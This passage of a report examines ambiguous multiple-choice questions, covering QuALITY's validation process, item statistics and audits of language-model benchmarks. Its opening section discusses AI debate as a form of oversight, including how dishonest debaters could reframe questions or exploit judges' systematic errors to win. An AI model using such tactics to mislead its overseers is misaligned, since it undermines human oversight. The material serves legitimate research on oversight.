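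The ambiguity in these cases is in the question. The OpenAI team tried to avoid such questions and use ones with a single right answer for anybody who understood the problem. Several questions that had seemed promising turned out to be underspecified. The team discovered this while constructing arguments for the dishonest side, when they saw "a pretty reasonable case for a different answer". They hoped that changing the setup would often fix the problem. If physics puzzles can be underspecified, questions about why a character in a story did something probably are more often. Writing out the best case for the wrong answer also seems like a useful check for any question-writer.

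Joe Collman's *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that a persuasive debater may lead a judge who understands the question perfectly well to decide a different question. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. The instructions tell the judge to choose the best answer to the question, but a judge who cares mainly about consequences might choose Bob's. Collman was over 99 percent confident that this is an issue for perfect debaters facing such a judge, but called the discussion of its practical implications more speculative.

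One commenter objected that the judge can use Bob's information without declaring Bob right. The judge could say that "4" is the correct answer and still be very interested in the plan. Collman's argument depends on the judge also caring about how the verdict will affect training, since choosing Bob would train the system to give more answers like his.

A debater does not have to go as far as Bob. Collman expects more capable systems to move gradually from clarifying the question to adjusting it, extending it, and finally ignoring it. The early stages resemble a dispute over an ambiguous item. For example, a debater might persuade the judge that the question is really about what the patrol could see, a "clarification" that favors the answer "invisible".

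According to Collman, limiting debaters to multiple-choice answers seems to remove the problem in practice, though in theory a judge could still pick a wrong option for the sake of its consequences. The limit excludes Bob's plan, which would not be on the list, but it doesn't solve the ship case, because the answer that fits the altered question is already one of the options. A fixed list can also leave out the only safe answer, which may be that the question rests on a misunderstanding. The judge in the "Rx" debate was in roughly this position, having to choose between two wrong options.

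### Judges who share a mistake

Even if the question and the debaters' terms are clear, the judge may make predictable mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Judge hacking means exploiting a judge's biases, and a recursive protocol narrows a debate to smaller and smaller claims, as the OpenAI format does.

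Systematic errors are worse than random ones in this format. If a judge misread one small claim in a hundred at random, the honest debater would still win the final round nearly every time. But a dishonest debater who knew that the judge always misread a certain kind of claim could try to steer every debate toward one. To be conservative, the OpenAI team deliberately made this easier by letting the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that its own safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point. The institute discusses ways to strengthen the protocol but expects them to solve only part of the problem.

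Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that juries might help. The standard case for a jury is that its members' individual errors cancel out. Suppose that every juror has the same chance of picking the distractor, that they decide independently, and that the majority wins:

| Chance that one juror picks the distractor | Jury of three picks it | Jury of seven picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
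| 60% | 65% | 71% |

A jury improves on a single judge when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong on the item. If the debate has persuaded most people to accept the loose reading, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. Jurors also may not be independent, and voting reduces error only when they are, as *SLMJury* (2026) notes about panels of models. Carro and colleagues, whose own tests of juries gave mixed results, report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata favor diverse juries because they predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias the jurors share. For an ambiguous word, the jurors would need to use the language differently, and models from different companies might not if they learned the word from similar text.

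These arguments don't establish how often ambiguity misleads real judges. That depends on how many questions contain a phrase with two useful readings and how often judges accept the wrong one. Researchers can only learn both by observation. The OpenAI team first planned statistical comparisons but switched to finding and fixing failures one at a time because it was faster.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how manipulation affects human judges. They asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or flawed logic. Overall, this moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

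However, the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and had not backfired with any of them. They had also told the debaters which style to use. As they acknowledge, the result does not show how often such tactics would arise outside the laboratory. It also provides little evidence about ambiguous wording, because the debaters could choose from seven logical fallacies, including the straw man and the false dilemma, but not equivocation.

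## How question-writers test for ambiguity: validation data and item statistics

Question-writers often miss a second meaning in their own wording because they know what they meant. To find it, they need to either ask a few careful readers whether the question is clear or look for patterns in the answers of a large group of test-takers. QuALITY, which supplied the stories for most of the debate experiments described so far, used careful readers.

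### Making and checking the QuALITY questions

Pang and colleagues recruited 22 writers through a freelancing site after giving 37 applicants a paid trial. Three of the researchers assessed each applicant's ten trial questions, partly on whether they were answerable and unambiguous. Each writer read articles of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions per article, with four options each. Two writers worked on each article, so it started with 20 questions.

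The researchers then recruited 45 crowdworkers to check the questions. To qualify, workers had to recognize at least one of two deliberately ambiguous questions. The researchers later found that another question in this qualifying test was accidentally ambiguous, so even people looking for ambiguity can write an ambiguous question without noticing.

In the first check, speed validation, workers could read the question and options for as long as they liked before opening the article. They then had 40 seconds to skim or search it before it disappeared, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Five workers did this for each question and earned 20 cents per correct answer. If most of them answered incorrectly, the question counted as hard. Average accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, probably because workers got better at searching. A question that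 counted as hard in an early round might therefore have counted as easy later.

In the second check, untimed validation, a worker read the whole article and answered all 20 questions, which took about an hour. Three people did this for questions in the training set, and five for questions in the development and test sets. After each question, they answered three more:

1. Is the question answerable and unambiguous?
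2. How much of the text does a reader need in order to answer it?
3. Which of the options you did not select was the best distractor?

The researchers used the second and third answers only as feedback for the writers. They kept a question if a majority agreed on an answer and a majority rated the question as answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88 percent) passed. For 274 of the original questions, the majority chose a different answer from the one the writer had marked. The keyed answer to a QuALITY question is therefore the one most careful readers chose, which is usually but not always the one the writer intended.

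### Could the bonus reward tricky wording?

Writers earned $12.50 per article, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most careful readers had to choose the writer's answer, most of them had to rate the question as answerable and unambiguous, and most hurried readers had to get it wrong. On average, about 40% of questions earned the bonus.

The last condition was meant to reward questions that require understanding the whole text. But hurried readers can also fail because of a distractor like "It was invisible", and a writer would still earn the bonus if enough careful readers preferred the key.

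A made-up example shows how the incentives could work. Suppose careful readers pick the key 95 percent of the time on a plain question and 70 percent of the time on a tricky one. Hurried readers pick it 50 percent of the time on the plain question, close to the real average of 48 percent, and 35 percent on the tricky one. Five people do each check, and they answer independently.

| Question | Chance that a careful reader calls it clear | Chance of earning the bonus | Average bonus |
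|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 50% | $0.60 |
| Tricky | 70% | 54% | $0.64 |
| Tricky | 50% | 32% | $0.38 |

With these numbers, the ambiguity question can discourage tricky wording only if more than about a third of careful readers notice the problem and report it, because below that share question-writers still gain from such wording.

The "yes" answer to the ambiguity question was "there is a single answer choice that is the most correct", so a reader who saw a case for "It was invisible" but thought "It was hidden" was better could honestly answer yes.

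This is a normal standard for multiple-choice tests. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) allows distractors to be partly right if experts can rank all the options along a single dimension. In one example, a patient has spreading muscle weakness, and experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely diagnosis and that the other four are somewhat likely. A word with two meanings can produce two rankings, as "humbleness" may do in the question about Si Pond. A reader who thinks of only one meaning will see one clear ranking and answer yes.

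The guide also suggests covering the options and trying to answer from the stem alone. Someone who did this with the ship question would probably say the ship was behind a ridge, which is closer to "hidden" than to "invisible". The check is harder to apply to a stem like "Which word least describes McGill?", because almost any word could be the answer.

Pay also discouraged readers from objecting. Careful readers earned 50 cents for a question only if their answer and their ambiguity rating both matched the majority's. Most questions got a "yes", so a reader who spotted a subtle second meaning could expect to lose money by reporting it. The researchers also dropped workers whose accuracy fell below 75 percent in a round. If a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40 percent of an article's questions, the researchers replaced that reader's answers with someone else's. These rules are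 sensible checks on carelessness, but they can also remove a careful reader who interprets the questions differently.

The results are consistent with some tricky wording getting through. Individual readers rated hard questions as answerable and unambiguous 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for easy ones. The gap is small, and people may just find difficult questions less clear. But a question with three readers could stay in the dataset with one objection, though not with two. If the objection rates of 7.2 percent for hard questions and 4.9 percent for easy ones applied to this group, about 22 percent of its hard questions and 15 percent of its easy ones had one reader who objected.

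Pang and colleagues also gave 367 of the finished questions to new readers, three for each question. The majority's answer matched the key for 97.0 percent of the easy questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones. In total, the majority's answer differed from the key on about 24 questions, but the new readers marked only 1.5 percent, or about five or six questions, as ambiguous or unanswerable. So when the new readers rejected the key, they usually thought the question was clear. Some had probably misread the story. Others may have taken a phrase in the loose sense without noticing the strict one, and asking readers whether a question is ambiguous can't detect that.

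None of this shows that writers used ambiguous wording on purpose, but the dismissal rules would have done little to stop them. Apart from missing deadlines, writers risked dismissal only if both fewer than 40 percent of their questions earned the bonus and fewer than 75 percent satisfied the careful readers, so a writer whose questions often defeated hurried readers was safe.

### What a majority vote lets through

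Suppose each careful reader picks the key with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of five pick it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The chance that all five pick it is just p⁵.

| p | Majority of three | Majority of five | All three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99.9% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 99% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 34% | 17% |
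| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

If three in ten careful readers reject the key, the question probably has a problem, but it would still pass a majority vote of five readers 84 percent of the time. Requiring every reader to accept the key would lower the pass rate to 17 percent with five readers, or 34 percent with three.

Suppose that one question in ten is ambiguous, with p = 0.7, and that p = 0.95 for the rest. Among the questions that pass a majority vote of five, 8.5 percent would still be ambiguous, compared with 2.4 percent after a unanimous vote. But requiring unanimity would also remove 23 percent of the clear questions, which is a problem for anyone building a large dataset but acceptable for researchers who need only a few hundred questions.

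Researchers can be even stricter by requiring every reader to call the question unambiguous, as Khan and colleagues did for their debates. If each of five readers has a 30 percent chance of noticing the ambiguity, regardless of which answer they choose, only about 3 percent of the ambiguous questions would pass both tests.

The ambiguous questions that pass are unrepresentative because they tend to be ones where nearly everybody takes the strict reading when left alone. For example, a question with p = 0.98 gets a unanimous vote from five readers 90 percent of the time, even if a skilled advocate could make a good case for the loose reading. An experiment that uses only such questions can test whether advocates can make an unpopular reading persuasive, but not how judges handle questions that already divide careful readers.

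Real votes are also less reliable than the formula suggests, because mistakes seem to concentrate on particular questions. In the main checks, individual readers agreed with the final key 91.2 percent of the time. If their disagreements had been spread evenly over the questions, a majority of three such readers would have matched the key 98 percent of the time. The new readers matched it 93.5 percent of the time overall. Part of the difference may be because the original readers' votes helped decide the key.

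Readers agreed much less about which wrong answer was best than about which answer was right. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The median was 0.71 for answers to the questions but only 0.21 for the best distractor. This could mean that many questions have several tempting distractors or none. Readers may also have thought less about the best distractor because their payment did not depend on it. In addition, readers who got a question wrong could not name the option they had chosen as the best distractor, though they could name the correct answer. Another group of readers might well have picked a different "best distractor" from the one an experiment assigns to a dishonest debater.

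### Item statistics

With more test-takers, question-writers can look for ambiguity by comparing the people who choose each option, without asking them about it. The standard statistics are difficulty and discrimination. An item's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. Its discrimination is the share of high scorers who answer correctly minus the share of low scorers who do. Some researchers instead measure discrimination as the correlation between answering the item correctly and the total score.

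The same subtraction works for each distractor. As Kehoe (1995) explains in *Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, the result should be positive for the key and negative for the distractors. Under a common rule, a distractor is working if at least 5 percent of people choose it and more low scorers than high scorers do.

*An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) applied this rule to 1,542 distractors from seven tests at a nursing program in Hong Kong. Only 52 percent were working, and 541 were each chosen by fewer than 5 percent of students, which usually means that they were too obviously wrong. But the 5 percent threshold is hard to meet on easy items. If 90 percent of people choose the key, three distractors split the other 10 percent, an average of 3.3 percent each. *Rarely selected distractors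 in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* found that 68 percent of distractors in a set of medical exams were each chosen by fewer than 5 percent of examinees, but only 32 percent were each chosen by fewer than 1 percent.

Distractors that many people choose, but not mainly low scorers, are a better place to look for ambiguous wording. Going by Tarrant and colleagues' totals, 196 distractors, or 13 percent, fit this description. Going by the figures in *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index*, for a test that 400 people took, 49 of 600 did, or 8 percent. Many of these are probably chance results. The nursing tests had between 73 and 146 students each, and the researchers compared the top and bottom 27 percent, so the smallest groups had about 20 people.

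### An example with 100 test-takers

Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak students, grouped by their scores on the rest of a test, answer the question about the patrol and the ship. The numbers are made up.

| Option | Strong | Weak | Share of all students | Strong minus weak, as a share of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was hidden (key) | 28 | 27 | 55% | +0.02 |
| It was invisible | 20 | 8 | 28% | +0.24 |
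| It had already taken off | 1 | 8 | 9% | −0.14 |
| It was on another planet | 1 | 7 | 8% | −0.12 |

The item has a reasonable difficulty of 0.55, and every distractor passes the 5 percent threshold. But the item's discrimination is almost zero because, as the last column shows, strong students are much more likely than weak students to choose "It was invisible", even though they correctly avoid the two options that contradict the story. Of the 48 strong students who chose one of the first two options, 42 percent chose "invisible", compared with 23 percent of the 35 weak students who did.

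The most natural explanation is that strong students knew where the ship was and were more likely to think of the loose reading. Real Statistics' *Item Analysis Interpretation* lists ambiguity that misleads only the top students as one cause of negative discrimination, but also notes that an item may be valid and just test a different skill from the rest of the test. A wrong key could also produce this pattern. Kehoe recommends suspicion when students choose one distractor more often than any other option, including the key, especially if high scorers prefer it. Here, fewer students chose the distractor than the key, so a teacher who checked only overall popularity would miss it.

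The teacher can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right, but could ask some of the 20 strong students why they chose "invisible" and check whether they had the facts of the story right.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap on this one item. If strong and weak students were equally likely to choose "invisible", the strong group would lead by this much less than one time in a hundred. But a test with 300 distractors could still contain one or two such gaps by luck.

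Discrimination statistics are much less reliable in smaller samples. Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, studied 691 items from an online question bank, each answered by at least 30 students. They randomly split the students for each item into two halves and calculated discrimination separately in each half. The two results correlated at only 0.15. Across 50 such splits, 78 percent of the items moved at least once between categories such as "poor" and "good". They recommend treating these statistics as an early warning that an item needs review, not as a final judgment. They also found no clear link between discrimination and negatively worded stems, a common worry for question-writers.

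A more basic limitation is that ambiguity doesn't always attract strong students. Suppose 12 strong students and 20 weak ones had chosen "invisible". Its figure would be −0.16, and the rule would count it as a working distractor. Yet all 32 might have understood the story and taken the word loosely. The statistics can't distinguish a distractor that exposes poor understanding from one whose wording misleads weaker students more often.

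Questions with higher discrimination can be less clearly written, so choosing questions by discrimination alone can favor the less clear ones. *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (Tian, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 questions generated with a single GPT-5 prompt and 100 from a system in which several GPT-5 agents planned, wrote and revised them. In a test with 572 participants, the system's questions had an average discrimination of 0.39, compared with 0.17 for the single prompt. Experts who didn't know which method had produced each question rated the system's distractors as more plausible (3.17 against 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 4) but its writing as less clear (3.02 against 3.39). The clarity rating covered both conciseness and ambiguity, and the experts judged nearly all the distractors to be clearly wrong, so the lower score may mostly reflect long sentences.

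QuALITY has too few readers per question for this kind of analysis, but its two checks allow a rough substitute, with careful readers standing in for strong students and hurried readers for weak ones. A distractor that careful readers choose more often than hurried readers do is worth re-examining, because reading the whole story should make wrong answers less attractive. With five people in each group, this comparison could only suggest which questions to reread.

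### Automated measures of plausibility

Trying out questions on hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which distractors will attract them. An early example is *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (Seyler, Yahya and Berberich, 2016), which generates quiz questions from a database of facts. For the question "This president from Illinois won a Grammy", the answer is Barack Obama, and Ronald Reagan is a harder distractor than Harry Truman because Reagan had a career in Hollywood. The system estimates how easy the question would be if each name were the answer, and treats a distractor as confusing if its estimate is close to the real answer's:

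confusability = 1 − |P(easy, answer) − P(easy, distractor)|

Seyler and colleagues estimated how confusing a distractor is from how often Wikipedia pages link to each name and how often the same pages link to two names. They generated 10,000 questions with two distractors each and picked the 400 where the distractors' scores differed most. Crowdworkers agreed with the system about which distractor was more confusing 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement would probably have been lower on questions with a smaller difference. The score ignores how the question is worded because the researchers wanted to test factual knowledge and not linguistic ability.

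Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, used a reading-comprehension model that does take the wording into account. Given the passage, it gives each option a probability of being correct. Distractors with higher probabilities are supposed to be more plausible. The plausibility score for a whole question is 1 minus the highest probability. If the model gave 70 percent to "hidden", 20 percent to "invisible" and 10 percent to the other two options together, the score would be 0.3.

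Raina and colleagues compared these scores with the choices of real candidates on 448 Cambridge English exam questions. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the model's ranking and the candidates' was 0.25 on average for the distractors within a question, and 0.22 for whole questions. The model gives only a weak indication of what will tempt people. It is also old, but a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily predict mistakes better, because a model that nearly always gives the key almost all the probability leaves very little for any distractor, including the ones that people find tempting.

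The researchers also tested a check for distractors that might be correct, in which the model judged each option separately. On the Cambridge questions, it flagged 13 percent of the distractors as possibly correct and failed to recognize about a third of the keyed answers. But the researchers measured accuracy by assuming the answer key was always right, so flagging a distractor that really was defensible counted as an error. A fair test would need people to reread the flagged options and decide which were defensible.

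A similar problem affects attempts to make distractors more plausible. When Raina and colleagues asked ChatGPT to do this for a set of English exam questions from China, the reading model's accuracy fell from 85 to 75 percent. They took this as a sign that the questions were harder. But accuracy would also fall if some of the new distractors were correct, and the researchers did not have people check them.

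More recent work uses students' choices directly. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) describes a model that compares two distractors for a computer science question, reasons about the misconceptions behind them, and predicts which one students are more likely to choose. The researchers used these predictions to train a second model to write distractors. This could be useful when students choose wrong answers because of misconceptions, but if they choose a distractor because it is defensible, the training would reward the second model for writing more like it. One safeguard would be to predict the choices of strong and weak students separately and send any distractor that strong students prefer to a human reviewer.

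## Audits of finished benchmarks

Few benchmarks go through checks as thorough as QuALITY's. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23 percent reported no quality control. Auditors therefore have to look for faulty items in benchmarks that people already use. Their methods find many wrong keys and badly written stems, but most of these methods would miss a distractor like "It was invisible".

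### Nineteen writing rules

BenchMarker is also the name of a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice items for three kinds of fault:

- **Contamination.** The toolkit searches the web for the stem and the correct answer. If an item appears online almost word for word, models may have seen it in training. This can hide an ambiguous item, because a model that has memorized the key may choose it however defensible a distractor is.
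- **Shortcuts.** Three models try to answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. The toolkit flags an item if they find the key without working out the question.
- **Writing errors.** Models check the item against 19 rules, one at a time.

The rules come from a 2006 study of nursing exams led by Marie Tarrant, and educators treat an item that breaks two or more of them as unacceptable. Some concern layout, such as putting numerical options in ascending order. Five bear directly on wording:

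| Rule | What it requires | An item that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear language | Readers can take the wording in only one way | "What lasts only as long as the antibodies survive in body fluids?" |
| Focused stem | The stem presents one clear question | "What are social?" |
| Problem in stem | The stem states the whole problem without relying on the options | "Winter in the Northern Hemisphere means" |
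| Single best answer | No other option is equally correct | The stem asks where to get something woolen that nobody can wear, and the options include "fabric store" and "clothing factory" |
| No vague terms | Options avoid unquantified words such as "often" | "a much less amount of water" |

The wool item closely resembles the ship item. A clothing factory has plenty of woolen cloth, but whether you can "get" it there depends on whether "get" means "buy" or just "obtain".

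The ship item would probably pass. Its stem is one clear question, "invisible" isn't a vague quantity, and the rule about a single best answer excludes only equally correct alternatives, so "hidden" only has to be slightly better. The clear-language rule is the most likely to catch the problem, but the checking model would have to detect both senses of "invisible" and classify the ambiguity as a clear flaw, because it is instructed to pass borderline cases.

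### How reliable the flags are

Balepur and colleagues tested their method against 8,042 human judgments. Graduate students in computer science made 229 judgments about contamination, 271 about shortcuts and 3,419 about writing errors in benchmark items. The other 4,123 were existing labels for writing errors in university exams.

The main measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows for agreement by chance:

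kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On benchmark items, GPT-5 agreed with people about writing errors 81 percent of the time. Chance would produce about 62 percent agreement, so kappa was 0.19/0.38, or 0.50. On the university exams, GPT-5 agreed with people 87 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.30. Errors were much rarer in the exams, so a program that passed every item would have agreed with people 93 percent of the time.

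The published figures also imply that people confirmed roughly 64 percent of GPT-5's flags on benchmark items, and that GPT-5 caught about 62 percent of the errors people had marked. On the exams, people confirmed only about 29 percent of its flags, and it caught about half of the errors. This is accurate enough to compare benchmarks that differ a lot or to choose items for a person to reread, but not to delete items automatically, especially from a well-made exam, where most of the flags would be false alarms.

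These figures are also averages over all 19 rules, and the wording rules are among the hardest to check. Balepur and colleagues give a separate kappa for each rule for Command-R, an open-weight model from 2024. Kappa was 0.94 for spotting "none of the above", but 0.35 for clear language, 0.31 for a focused stem, 0.26 for a single best answer and 0.22 for vague terms. The finished toolkit uses whichever model did best on each rule, so it should do better than this. Wording is still harder to check than the presence of "none of the above", because deciding whether a phrase is ambiguous takes the same judgment that divided careful readers of QuALITY.

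### Effects on scores and rankings

Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of them, 90 percent or more of the items appeared to break at least two writing rules. In the four benchmarks built from student exams, the share ranged from 25 to 64 percent. Every item in HellaSwag broke at least two rules, partly because its task is to choose the best continuation of an unfinished description, and one of the rules forbids stems that the options have to complete.

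Ten models averaged 84 percent accuracy on items with at most one writing error and 75 percent on items with two or more, with each benchmark counting equally. On MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 academic subjects, the averages were 83 and 77 percent.

This doesn't show that unclear wording caused the extra mistakes. Items with several errors may also cover harder material, and an item can fall into that group by breaking any two of the 19 rules, including the one about the order of numbers. A better test would be to reword the items without changing their subject matter, then run the models again.

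Removing the items with two or more errors also reordered the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.927, compared with 0.986 when the researchers removed the same number of items at random. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

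One reason for caution is that Gemini models did the checking for 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone handled seven. If a model tends to flag items it would get wrong, removing those items will improve its rank.

### Harder distractors that are also correct

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with additional distractors written by language models. The ten models averaged 63 percent on it, compared with 79 percent on MMLU. But according to the toolkit, the rate of implausible distractors also rose, from 7 to 17 percent, and the rate of items with more than one correct answer from 10 to 22 percent. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the model-written distractors, "does not change", means the same thing.

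The distractor "does not change" is correct even on a strict reading, because it means the same as the key. A model that chooses it gets the physics right but is marked wrong. The same problem may have arisen when Raina and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more plausible distractors.

Extra correct answers probably explain only part of the drop on MMLU-Pro. If they affect another 12 percent of items, and models choose the wrong one of two correct options half the time, accuracy would fall by about 6 points, but it actually fell by 16.

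The toolkit's figures may also be too high. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, asked experts to re-annotate a sample of MMLU and estimated that 6.49 percent of its questions contain an error of any kind. The toolkit flags 10 percent for a second correct answer alone. Unless the experts missed many errors, some of those flags must be false alarms. The rise from 10 to 22 percent is more informative than either figure alone, though a longer list of options also gives the checking model more chances to raise a false alarm.

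Language models have trouble repairing items too. Balepur and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-5.2, items from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a list of each item's writing errors. After the models rewrote the items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but more than half of the items had a new error.

### Answering without the question

An option-only test shows a model the options without the question. If the model picks the key much more often than chance, the distractors are too weak, because something about them reveals that they are wrong. A wording-based distractor has the opposite fault of being too strong.

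With the stem and story hidden, a model sees only the ship item's four options, "It was hidden", "It was invisible", "It had already taken off" and "It was on another planet". It might guess that the key is one of the two similar options, because writers often include a near-copy of the key, but it would have little basis for choosing between them. The problem with "invisible" is how it fits the stem and the story, which the test removes. A benchmark full of such items could therefore get a low option-only score and appear sound.

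Fixing one fault can cause the other. Rewording the distractor as "Nobody could have seen it from anywhere" removes the loose reading but breaks BenchMarker's rule against absolute terms. Educators discourage words like "nobody" in options because students learn that options containing them are usually false.

A high score from the options alone isn't always a bad sign. Models shown only the options in TruthfulQA found the correct answer in 83 percent of items, but they had usually also inferred the question, and only 6 percent of items counted as having a shortcut.

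A study of legal exams shows how one item can have both faults. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 official questions for prospective appeal judges in Ukraine. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. In English translation, the key is "Perform minor everyday transactions" and one distractor is "Perform various everyday transactions".

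Only "minor" is the legal term, so a model trained on the civil code can recognize the key without seeing the question. But the distractor is true if read loosely, since a child who buys bread and a bus ticket has performed various everyday transactions. It is false only if read strictly, as allowing everyday transactions of any size, which the law does not. The distractor is therefore too easy to reject for someone who remembers the legal phrase, and possibly too plausible for someone who reasons from what the words mean.

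### Repairs that create new cues

Ovcharov first tried filtering out the questions that a model could answer without the stem. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times, in random orders, and it picked the key 38.3 percent of the time. Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times, along with a few that had too many unreadable answers. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected by chance.

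GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5 percent of them correctly with the question hidden. A preference for a particular letter can produce a misleading score, though. A small Llama model scored 29.2 percent, but it chose A for 92 percent of the questions, and A was the most common correct answer. Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model's letter habits would earn on their own. The Llama model then had almost no advantage left, but GPT-5.6 still had 26.5 points that letter preference didn't explain.

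This kind of filtering may also raise the share of questions with wording-based distractors. It keeps the questions where Haiku preferred a distractor or had no consistent favorite, which would usually include questions like the ship item. If one question in ten were like that and the filter kept them all, removing a third of the total would raise their share to about 15 percent. With the question visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.5 percent of a sample of the removed questions correctly but only 74 percent of a sample of the retained ones. The retained questions are harder, but it's impossible to tell from these scores how many are harder because a distractor is defensible.

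Ovcharov then replaced the distractors in 197 questions with correct answers to other questions on similar subjects, matched for type and length. The new distractors were all real law, so invented-sounding wording no longer identified them as wrong. But Sonnet's option-only accuracy fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, well below chance, so something about the key now led the model to avoid it. Choosing replacements for their similarity to the question had made the three distractors resemble one another and left the key different from them. Choosing them for their similarity to the key reversed the pattern without removing it.

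According to Ovcharov, a score of 16.8 percent is as exploitable as one of 38.6 percent, because a test-taker can do the opposite of what the model does. That is an exaggeration for four-option questions, since someone who rejected Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right 27.7 percent of the time (0.832/3). But a model trained on such questions might learn to use the cue more effectively.

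Some of the borrowed distractors may also be correct, and option-only accuracy can't detect this. Each is a true statement of law, so it is wrong only if the stem rules it out, and a loosely worded stem may not. Sonnet's accuracy with the question visible fell from 79.2 to 74.6 percent after the replacement, perhaps because the new distractors were harder but still wrong, or because some were also correct.

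Sonnet's own distractors did no better. Its option-only accuracy was 38.1 percent with them and 27.4 percent with the original ones, though with only 113 questions the difference could be due to chance.

Only the format used in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, prevented option-only guessing. Its four-choice questions list several numbered statements in the stem and offer options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing by themselves. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8 percent with the stem hidden. This format moves any ambiguity from the options into the numbered statements, where it can mislead test-takers just as much. If statement ii were "The ship was invisible", test-takers would still have to decide what "invisible" meant.

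### How models divide their probability

Option-only tests record which answer a model picks. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, also used the probability that a model gives to each option when it can see the question. They describe every item by two numbers. One is the probability of the model's top choice. The other, called normalized residual entropy, measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options:

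H = −Σ p′ log₂ p′ / log₂(k − 1)

Here k is the number of options, and p′ is an option's share of the probability left over after the top choice. H is 1 if the other options split this remainder equally and close to 0 if one of them gets nearly all of it.

Suppose a model assigns "hidden" a probability of 70 percent. If the other three options get 10 percent each, H is 1. If "invisible" gets 28 percent and the remaining two get 1 percent each, H is about 0.27. A low H and an uncertain top choice therefore look like a promising sign of a single strong distractor.

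Which items have low values depends on the model. Song and Park compared item rankings from three small models, and the average correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 across benchmarks. They therefore use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks. They treat each item as a point, with the two numbers as coordinates, and calculate the average distance between points. This distance was 0.404 for ARC, a set of school science questions, and 0.479 for MMLU. A larger distance means that the items vary more in how confident the models are and how the distractors compete, not that the benchmark is better or worse.

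To find individual faulty items, Song and Park replaced the distractors with city names such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. This should make the correct answer obvious, and the models' average accuracy rose to between 98.5 and 99.7 percent on each of four benchmarks. The researchers inspected 30 items that models still got wrong and found that the replacement had caused the problem in 21 of them. For instance, Tokyo is a good answer to a question that asked where some people went to try blowfish, and any city is correct when a question asks which option is not part of an atom.

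The other nine items had possible faults too. Three had a wrong key, three had a context that did not determine the answer, and one had a stem and key that differed in scope. Another depended on an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In the ninth, a spreadsheet had turned fractions into dates, so the probability of rolling a three on a die appeared as "6-Jan".

This method can't detect a wording-based distractor because it removes the original distractors. Every model would get the ship item right if the options were "It was hidden", "Paris", "Seoul" and "Tokyo". The method finds items whose key looks wrong even when no distractor is plausible.

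Song and Park checked their method against the expert labels from Gema and colleagues. Their sample of MMLU shared 373 questions with the expert one, and the experts had marked nine of these as faulty. The city-name test flagged two questions, both faulty. When Song and Park added a second check, in which GPT-4o-mini looked for unclear questions and options, the combined method flagged 11 questions, including four of the faulty ones, and missed the other five. Both results are far better than picking questions at random, but the success rates are very uncertain because only nine questions were faulty.

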